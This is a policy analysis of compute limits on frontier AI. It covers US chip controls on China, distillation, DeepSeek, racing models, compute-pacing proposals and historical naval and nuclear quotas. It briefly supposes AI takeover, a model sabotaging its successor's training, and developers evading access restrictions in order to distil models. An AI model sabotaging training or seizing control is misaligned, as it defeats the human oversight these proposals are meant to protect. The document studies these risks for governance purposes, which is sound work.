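Distillation still requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result of distillation depends partly on how much compute the copier has for training. Fist and colleagues write that a student model gains less the smaller it is relative to its teacher. A binding chip limit would therefore reduce both how much a state could copy and how much it could discover for itself.

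ChinaTalk argues that distillation is one part of a broader advantage it calls "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another. A developer a few months behind the frontier knows which methods work and can skip the ones that failed. Suppliers often sell their newest training data and reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise) to leading laboratories first, then more widely at a much lower price. Followers also benefit from leaked secrets and published research. None of this requires access to an American model, so cutting off distillation would remove only part of the advantage.

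American companies began a partial test of these claims in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation narrows the gap by 6.5 months, it should widen considerably over the following year. Tom's Hardware has reported an estimate that the gap could reach nine months.

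The test is imperfect because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad in the same period. The defences may also fail where copying matters most. ChinaTalk notes that a customer who uses Claude to write software sees every file it edits and every test it runs, even if its reasoning stays hidden. A follower can check the code automatically and train on what works. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

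### DeepSeek and the uses of scarcity

DeepSeek is the main evidence cited for the claim that the controls backfired. It released V3, a conventional language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, the next month. amistrongeryet, in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, describes V3 as a largely successful attempt to catch up with GPT-4, and R1 as somewhat weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models but ahead of everyone else's. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

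The $6 million was the estimated cost of the final training run, which used 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. It excluded the company's experiments, staff and chip purchases. The final run is usually less than half of the total cost, as the spending of other Chinese developers shows.

On one reading, scarcity made DeepSeek inventive. Nvidia had slowed the exchange of data between chips in the H800, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the amount of data that chips have to exchange. They also developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in this kind of research. If shortages produce such savings, a chip quota would lose its effect faster than past trends suggest.

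But the overall saving was not unusual. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. If efficiency triples each year, the slowest of the published estimates, the compute needed would fall almost sevenfold in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so its true gain was more than fivefold, but it would have to be far larger to exceed the tenfold annual gain that Epoch AI considers most likely.

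ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, argues that there is little reason to expect a laboratory with few chips to be quicker to find ways of saving compute than one with many. The laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and it also gains from using its chips efficiently. American companies rarely publish their methods, so outsiders see more of the savings made in China than of those made in the United States. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its American rivals can use them too.

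DeepSeek also had help from other developers' work. According to Just Security, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect answers from American models for distillation, and of using disguised third-party connections to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Much of the research was also already public. Epoch AI notes, for example, that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a leading protein-prediction system, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are large enough to close the whole gap.

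The evidence slightly favours the second reading. Scarcity seems to have influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on more than how fast they made progress overall. A proper test would compare the compute savings that laboratories with many chips and laboratories with few chips found in the same years, but those with many chips keep their savings secret.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In the same interview he said that China would always be a follower if it did not move from imitation to originality.

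### Whether the controls worked

In a 2026 post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because of their talent, their use of loopholes and their distillation of American models. Chinese laboratories are certainly short of chips. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a lack of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude "just to be fast", and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases after the United States tightened the rules on overseas rental.

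But the controls explain only part of the shortage. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for their Chinese counterparts. The AI Futures Project cites a ratio of about four for spending on AI chips in 2025.

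Based on these figures, the United States would have had between 4 and 7.5 times as much compute as China if chips had simply followed spending. The controls raised that to 16 times, an increase of between one and two doublings. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, the controls would account for roughly 3.5 to 6.5 months of the lead that compute alone should give. The true effect may be larger, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

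By the same rough arithmetic, leaks have lost the United States more time than the controls have gained. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only ten times as much. At the same rate per doubling, closing that gap would add about 7.5 to 11 months to the US lead. They want Congress to restrict the chips that China can still buy, smuggle or rent, and to stop sales of the machinery that Chinese factories still import.

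Critics of the controls think any delay will be temporary and that China will build an industry it otherwise would not have. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, expects Beijing to reach advanced capability anyway, "probably within a handful of years". It argues that shutting authoritarian states out will persuade them to develop frontier technology without American involvement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company lost its Chinese market because of the controls. He wants to sell chips to Chinese developers to keep them dependent on American technology. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

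Supporters reply that China was already determined to make its own chips. Its government set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. So far the extra effort has produced little computing power compared with American output. Huang also has an interest in selling more chips. The critics' strongest evidence is Beijing's refusal of the H200, which suggests that lifting the controls would no longer undo the push for self-sufficiency. The critics may be right over ten years even if the controls delayed China over the first four.

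Whether the controls succeeded also depends on what the United States was trying to prevent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models take less compute to deploy, which lets China gather industrial data without the most advanced hardware. Controls on training compute could succeed completely and still leave China ahead in applying AI to manufacturing. Heim's commentary for RAND similarly argues that controls can slow a whole industry more easily than they can stop any particular training run.

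### Applying the result to a limit on both sides

An agreed quota would restrict both states, whereas the US controls restricted China and were meant to widen the gap between the two. The American stock of chips grew quickly throughout, so the controls give almost no evidence about how much frontier AI development would slow if the leading laboratories also ran short of chips.

China's stock of chips also grew under the controls, through purchases, rentals and its own factories. A quota that froze both countries' stocks would be more severe than anything Chinese developers have faced, so the estimate that the controls set them back only a few months could understate a quota's effect. Chinese developers could also copy American advances, which a limit on both countries would slow.

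The evidence on evasion is harder to apply to an agreement. China never agreed to the controls, so its government had no duty to stop smugglers or count chips, and American inspectors could not look for chips in China. Under an agreement, Beijing would have to declare its chips and could police its companies. It could also hide chips, with far more resources than a smuggling network has. The Malaysian case shows only that a third country can reduce the trade quickly when it has a reason to.

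Four years of controls have also changed what an agreement would have to cover. In 2022, a quota on Chinese chips could have relied largely on the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. Huawei and its suppliers now produce AI chips that don't appear in any foreign company's records. As these companies expand, inspectors would have to be in China to verify a growing share of its chips.

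## Models of what a slowdown would do to the frontier and to the lead

The American controls held back the follower while the leader kept growing. Nobody has observed a race in which the leader or both sides slow down, so estimates for those cases come from models. Some use game theory to explain why competitors neglect safety. Others simulate how quickly AI would improve if companies had less compute for research.

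### Why rivals neglect safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) set out the basic model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a disaster happens, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

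Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore prefers to gamble when s is greater than Δ/e, so the most safety that a leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, the winning system causes a disaster 70% of the time. Narrowing the lead to 0.1 raises the risk to 90%. Halving the enmity while keeping the lead at 0.3 lowers the risk to 40%.

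In this model, a uniform training cap would make both rivals more reckless because it narrows the lead. But a cap also reduces the reward for neglecting safety, since a developer at the cap cannot put the compute it saves into a larger run. If skipping every precaution gained a team only half as much speed, the same lead would allow twice as much safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much precautions slow a team, which nobody has measured. A quota that cut both sides' chips by the same proportion would leave the lead roughly unchanged. A limit low enough to stop anyone from building the decisive system, which is MIRI's aim, would end the contest.

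Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about one another's capabilities. A leader that knows its lead is tiny also knows that it has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Publishing capability measurements could therefore increase the pressure on both sides to take risks. However, the model does not include an agreement between the teams, so it leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is reassuring each side that the other is not cheating.

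*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models competitors that divide their effort between safety and performance. When safety takes less effort, competitors may push performance harder, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Rivals that share safety research without limiting performance might therefore reduce the risk by less than they expect.

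AI companies face the competitive pressure described in these models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

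In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one decision, one team wins, and safety research does not accumulate over time, so delay has no value in itself. Most people who want a slowdown want it because they think researchers would use the extra time well, and that cannot be assessed with a model that leaves out time.

### Simulating less compute for research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might speed up its own development. It starts with the trend in the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It extends that trend to a milestone called Automated Coder, when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast AI would improve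 once it no longer needed human researchers.

Compute enters the simulation mainly through experiments. The model combines experiment compute and coding labour in the formula

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X is the rate at which a company gets experiments done, C is its experiment compute after an allowance for diminishing returns, L is its coding labour and α sets their relative weight. The default value of ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Extra coders, human or artificial, therefore only partly make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity, 2.58 and roughly zero, lie on either side of that value. If the higher one is right, limiting research compute would slow progress much less than the simulation implies.

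In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used the model to test rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, because otherwise they could use the compute reserved for customers to improve their models.

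The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding which work counts as safety research. A company that did capability research in the published share would fund that work alone but share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that safety work would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute, so it simulates the rule as if 10% were left for capability research. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and increase it once auditors had determined which details companies could keep private.

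The projected slowdown is largest at relatively low capability levels, although the group thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when AI systems are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a similar rule from the same group, under which companies could use no more than 15% of their compute for capability research from January 2027. It roughly estimates that this would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

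The example company in their proposal spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute to just under a quarter of its current level. IFP's estimate of the American lead implies 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute. At that rate, the cut would set the company back about seven months. The simulated delay is longer, probably because slower research also postpones the point at which AI speeds up its own development.

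#### A limit on the age of research models

AI Futures Project also tested a rule that would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule allows faster progress than the compute shares at first but slows it more at higher capability levels. A nine-month-old model is not far behind the frontier today, but if the frontier moved five times as fast, the gap would equal almost four years of progress at today's pace.

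The rule would therefore impose little burden if AI research never speeds up much, so people who doubt that it will might accept the rule. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor. Readers of the proposal objected that developers would build up new capabilities with less experience of how those capabilities behave in use, and that "finished training" is hard to define when companies keep updating a model. Auditors would also have to identify which uses of AI count as research. Neither a training cap nor a chip quota directly addresses the use of AI in research, so an agreement could add an age limit to either.

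#### How far to trust the simulated delays

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its December 2025 revision made the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because the group changed how it modelled automated research, not because of new evidence. METR (2026) points out that changing a single setting, which governs whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, could move the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

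A one-year delay is small compared with that uncertainty. The simulation is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates, because an error in the starting date affects the results for every rule. The comparison depends on automated research speeding up progress, and IFP finds limited evidence that it does. Anthropic's tests suggested faster growth with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

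*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether a slowdown is needed to get most of the safety benefit. In the model, one company divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress can be delayed. If full-speed development carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on would reduce the chance to 51%. If the starting risk were 25%, it would fall to 14%. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

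That result comes from a model with one company and no rival, and it assumes that safety research reliably reduces the danger. The model also limits the delay a regulator may impose, so it cannot show what a much longer slowdown would achieve. In an example from AI Futures Project that also starts at 75%, a slowdown guided by outside risk assessors reduces the chance of takeover to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

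### Why a short pause may gain nothing

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that an overhang can cancel the effect of a short pause. During a six-month ban on large training runs, chips and methods would keep improving. When the ban ended, developers could train much larger models than before, and progress would be faster than normal until the overhang was used up.

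The timing of a slowdown matters because preparation is most productive during what felipecalerof calls a critical window, when AI is close to a dangerous capability but has not reached it. Researchers can then study nearly dangerous systems and use them in safety work. A pause that ends before the window opens only postpones it, and the rebound could shorten it. A slowdown that lasts throughout the window gives people more time when it is most useful.

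Ho and colleagues' figures of 0.55 points of progress a year, about 0.30 of it from better methods, give a rough idea of a cap's effect. The table assumes a window one point wide, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a cap that starts at the size of the largest run when the window opens. It also assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as without one.

| Policy during the window | Yearly rise in capability | Time to cross the window | Largest possible run at the end, relative to the cap |
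|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or a pause that ended earlier | 0.55 | 22 months | No cap |
| Cap that doubles each year | 0.41 | 29 months | 7 times larger |
| Fixed cap | 0.30 | 40 months | 160 times larger |

The fixed cap gains 18 months, compared with seven months for the cap that doubles each year, but it leaves an overhang more than 20 times as large. A developer that broke the fixed cap at the end of the window could jump ahead by about 0.85 points, or a year and a half of normal progress, so the temptation to cheat would grow throughout the agreement. felipecalerof adds that a larger overhang makes the forbidden capability cheaper to reach, which could put it within reach of more companies and states and would make enforcement harder.

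A chip quota would prevent much of this, because the last column of the table depends on developers' chip stocks continuing to grow. If a quota froze both states' stocks, the overhang would come mostly from compute that the states used for other purposes. Long limits may also slow chip development. felipecalerof notes that if developers bought fewer chips for several years, chipmakers would have less money and experience to improve them. It is uncertain how strong that effect would be while other customers are still short of chips.

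One critic of short pauses, felipecalerof, still lists cases for a full pause: harm that arrives suddenly, a lack of warning signs, and preparation that takes so long that slowing down is not enough. It is unclear how anyone would know when the time for a pause had come. If governments started too early, they would build up an overhang while the delay achieved little.

### A cap and a tax on research compute

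felipecalerof proposes a set of limits that governments could tighten or loosen as evidence arrived. The main one is an annual cap on each company's total R&D compute. A tax would apply to use just below the cap, at rates that rise as a company approaches it, and small developers would be exempt from the tax. A cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop.

The ceiling protects against dangers that could appear suddenly, while the tax gives society more time to adjust to gradual changes. Without the single-run cap, a company could spend its entire R&D allowance on one enormous model. A large run is also harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments are. Companies that showed they could manage the risks of faster progress could earn a higher ceiling.

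As AI became more profitable, companies would be willing to pay more, so the tax would slow them less, though this would also limit the overhang. Inspectors could check a company's declared R&D compute by subtracting the compute it uses to serve customers from its total. A dishonest company might still label research as customer use. It might also split itself into several firms, so the government would have to count related firms together.

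A ceiling on each state's R&D compute would cover the experiments that a training cap misses and, unlike a chip quota, would leave states free to use any number of chips for the rest of the economy. But inspectors would have to see what every chip was doing, while a quota mainly requires them to count chips. A ceiling that applied to each company would also restrain the leaders first and allow followers to catch up, which felipecalerof regards as a disadvantage for some kinds of risk.

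IFP suggests a more selective approach, in which governments would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm. They would move compute from that research to customers or safety work only after companies passed agreed thresholds. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today, so the policy would do more to prevent an extreme acceleration than to slow the present race.

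### What the leader loses by slowing alone

If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to a state's lead, a state that halves its compute loses about three months of its lead, once. A rule that limits research to a fixed share of a company's chips also causes a one-time loss, because research compute grows again as the company buys more chips.

A fixed ceiling would shrink the American lead further each year. If American compute stayed constant while China's doubled annually, the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead every year, and its sixteenfold compute advantage would disappear after four years. If Chinese compute grew fivefold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs have grown since 2020, the United States would lose 7.5 months a year and its compute advantage would last less than two years. China's shortage of chips makes the second case unlikely.

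The next table applies the same conversion to several one-sided American limits. In every row except the last, it assumes that Chinese developers' research compute stays the same. Copying is assumed to recover either half of the lead that compute would otherwise give or up to 6.5 months of it, and the two assumptions fit today's gap equally well.

| American research compute | Remaining advantage over China | Lead from compute | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
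|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halved | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Cut from 64% of chips to 15% | 3.8 times | 6.2 months | 3.1 | none |
| Cut from 64% of chips to 10% | 2.5 times | 4.3 months | 2.1 | none |
| Fixed while China's doubles twice | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 | none |

Where the last column shows no lead, the two sides are level, and China would need more research compute or better methods to move ahead. With a sixteenfold advantage, the United States could make any of the cuts in the table and still have more research compute than China. With the fivefold advantage that the AI Futures Project once assumed, the United States would have less than China if it cut research from 64% of its chips to 10%.

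The size of the American advantage therefore matters more than the exact value of a doubling, which is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, which implies 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, halving American compute would set American developers back by about the whole observed lead. Nobody has tested any of these rates by halving a leading developer's chips. They all assume that the past relation between compute and capability would hold for a company that had just lost most of its research budget.

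A lead in chips can also differ in length from a lead in what models can do. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that overseas rentals provide a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing that third would set China's models back about two months, not the six in the title. But the article measures "compute lead", and six months would fit the time that China might need to replace the lost chips if its stock grew about 2.3-fold a year.

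### Whether China would catch up

AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. This implies that Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two thirds of the American pace without new American work to learn from, though nobody has observed how fast they progress unaided.

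ChinaTalk uses a different method and reaches a similar figure, estimating that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both estimates depend on the same measurements of China's lag and on limited evidence about distillation.

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. Limiting companies' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models longer before release could preserve or widen the lead. If copying American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies, and American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese companies would have no fresh models to learn from during the delay. Release delays would not slow the frontier, however, because companies would keep developing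 stronger models internally.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves because chips can run more AI researchers and workers. A country that slowed its research but kept its chips could speed up again later. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American companies each had a third of the American total, each would have only three times as much compute as a single Chinese project, which would shorten the lead that compute provides from about ten months to five.

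American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, according to AI Futures Project, so racing to build a much stronger model might give China the same model soon afterwards. A slowdown could therefore increase the American lead at the point where it matters most, if companies improve their security during it.

Opponents of a slowdown point to the size of the American lead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who supports slowing down but has argued that democracies cannot slow by more than their lead without letting projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies could overtake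 American ones if Washington failed to protect its advantage in compute.

The opponents' concern is reasonable, because a lead of six or seven months leaves little room for error. If the United States overestimated its advantage or reacted too late, it might not recover. The estimates that favour slowing assume it would notice and speed up in time. But the opponents' argument does not specify how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China depends less on test results than on exaggerated beliefs about other Chinese strengths, so a wider lead might not make American leaders more willing to slow.

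The usefulness of a one-sided slowdown depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time for negotiation and convince Beijing that Washington was serious. If China refused a deal, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This proposal gives a short pause a diplomatic purpose that felipecalerof's analysis leaves out, though nobody knows whether Beijing would respond as Lifland hopes.

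The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown could gain a year or so, and an agreement with China could gain years, possibly decades. A longer agreement would leave both states with more chips that they were not using to improve AI. If it collapsed, both could turn those chips to research at once and progress could become extremely fast, which is why Plan A relies on mutual compute destruction. Without an agreement, the United States might have to act before its inspectors and monitoring equipment were ready. The group thinks an international pause with no preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips.

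## What earlier quotas on arms and commodities did to competition

Governments have divided quotas among rivals before, on battleships, nuclear missiles and oil. Unlike the simulations, these cases show how governments behaved once limits applied to both sides. Three cases are too few to establish how often quotas work, and wars, recessions and new weapons would have changed the competition in each case anyway. They are better evidence of where competitors put their effort after a quota restricted one form of competition.

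### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships than they wanted to pay for. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished. He based each country's share on its existing strength, including ships under construction, which gave a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's delegates wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, because their naval planners thought a smaller fleet could not defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the delegates' telegrams and learned that their government would accept six.

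In return, Washington and London pledged not to turn their Pacific islands into bases for challenging Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), exempts Hawaii but covers Hong Kong and American islands farther west, such as Guam. A fleet is less dangerous without nearby bases, so the pledge made a 60% share worth more to Japan.

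The negotiators also had to agree on which ships were already complete. Hughes counted the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and therefore due for scrapping, but Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, though both had to scrap older ships to make room.

The treaty set long-run ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The governments planned to reach these ceilings as they replaced old ships. In the meantime, each navy could keep the ships they had listed by name, which left Britain with about 559,000 tons and Japan with about 301,000.

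The three largest navies had to dispose of all their other capital ships. Each navy had six months to strip these ships of guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and another year to finish sinking them, breaking them up or converting them into targets. With a few exceptions, nobody could begin a new battleship until November 1931, and after that only to replace one that was 20 years old. The treaty had no inspectors, but governments promised to tell one another the dimensions and building dates of each new ship. They also agreed not to transfer warships to foreign navies, or to build other countries ships that exceeded the treaty's size limits.

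### The move to cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers and other smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon designed cruisers to fit those limits. By 1928 Japan had laid down twelve with guns of about 8 inches, and Britain and the United States were building their own. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to cap the number of cruisers, largely because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade while the United States preferred fewer large ones.

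Designers also exploited gaps in treaty definitions. The Washington Naval Treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting. Chinese firms similarly bought gaming graphics cards that fell just below the American export limits.

The London treaty of 1930 closed both gaps. Its opening articles, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936 and required the three largest navies to dispose of more old ones. Later articles capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. For cruisers with 8-inch guns, the limits were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, which again gave Japan about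 60% of the American figure. Japan was allowed the same submarine tonnage as the other two. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

Many Japanese naval officers had demanded a 70% ratio in large cruisers and regarded a permanently lower one as an insult as well as a danger. Their faction gained influence after the London treaty, and by 1934 Japan was asking for a common ceiling for all the major navies. The United States and Britain refused. The 1922 treaty allowed any member to end the whole agreement from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934. The treaty did not specify what conditions would make it safe to end the limits. Finke (2026) found the same omission in every agreement surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at over 60,000 tons far exceeded the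 old limit of 35,000.

Competition in battleships therefore stopped for about 15 years and then resumed. For the first eight of those years, the navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaties only partly explain the pause. The Depression also cut naval budgets, and for much of the period the United States built fewer ships than it was allowed. Japan built close to its limits, so the gap between the fleets narrowed although the agreed ratio barely changed.

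### SALT I and multiple warheads

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the five-year Interim Agreement, known as SALT I, the first agreement to limit the long-range nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. It restricted launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, provided that each side retired older launchers as it expanded.

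SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. American engineers had been testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) since 1968. These let one missile release several warheads, each aimed at a different target, so a state can add warheads without adding launchers. The table uses estimates for land-based and submarine missiles from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran. It leaves out bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

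| End of year | American launchers | American missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 2,380 | 9,582 |

During the agreement's five years, the United States added almost 3,000 missile warheads without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, and by 1987 it had nearly five times as many missile warheads as in 1972. The Pentagon published lower totals for both countries, partly because it counted fewer bomber weapons, but its figures also show rapid growth.

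In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, argued for banning MIRVs. He told colleagues that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) takes its title from this phrase. The White House and the Pentagon opposed a ban. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where he thought the United States had the advantage. The first Soviet MIRVs followed the American ones by only about four years, so that advantage was short-lived.

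The record supports a weaker claim than Kieninger's conclusion that SALT I spurred the arms race. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in the late 1960s and had chosen MIRVs before the talks began. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, points out that the MIRV programme would double the number of warheads on land-based missiles, and that Washington had no plans to build more of those missiles. The limit therefore stopped nothing the United States had planned and did not restrict its MIRV programme. The briefing paper says the agreement did halt an active Soviet expansion of silos.

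*The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) contains conflicting explanations of why the superpowers wanted MIRVs. Two contributors argue that American leaders feared the nuclear balance would otherwise tilt towards Moscow. Two others think the Soviet Union mainly wanted to match the United States, and that a ban around 1970 would have made the rivalry much less intense. On either account, both governments would probably have built MIRVs even without SALT I. The agreement failed because it limited the number of missile launchers, which no longer determined how much damage each side could do.

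Putting several warheads on each missile was also more dangerous than building more missiles. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. If each carries several accurate warheads, one missile can destroy several silos, so both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, doubts this and says that everyone involved knew warhead numbers would soar. Kissinger later argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads had made limits on launchers obsolete.

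Uncertainty about the new weapons added to the fear. Some American intelligence projections put the number of Soviet warheads on land-based missiles as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Norris and colleagues' estimate for 1985 is 6,420. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes a massive American build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the Soviet modernisation programme.

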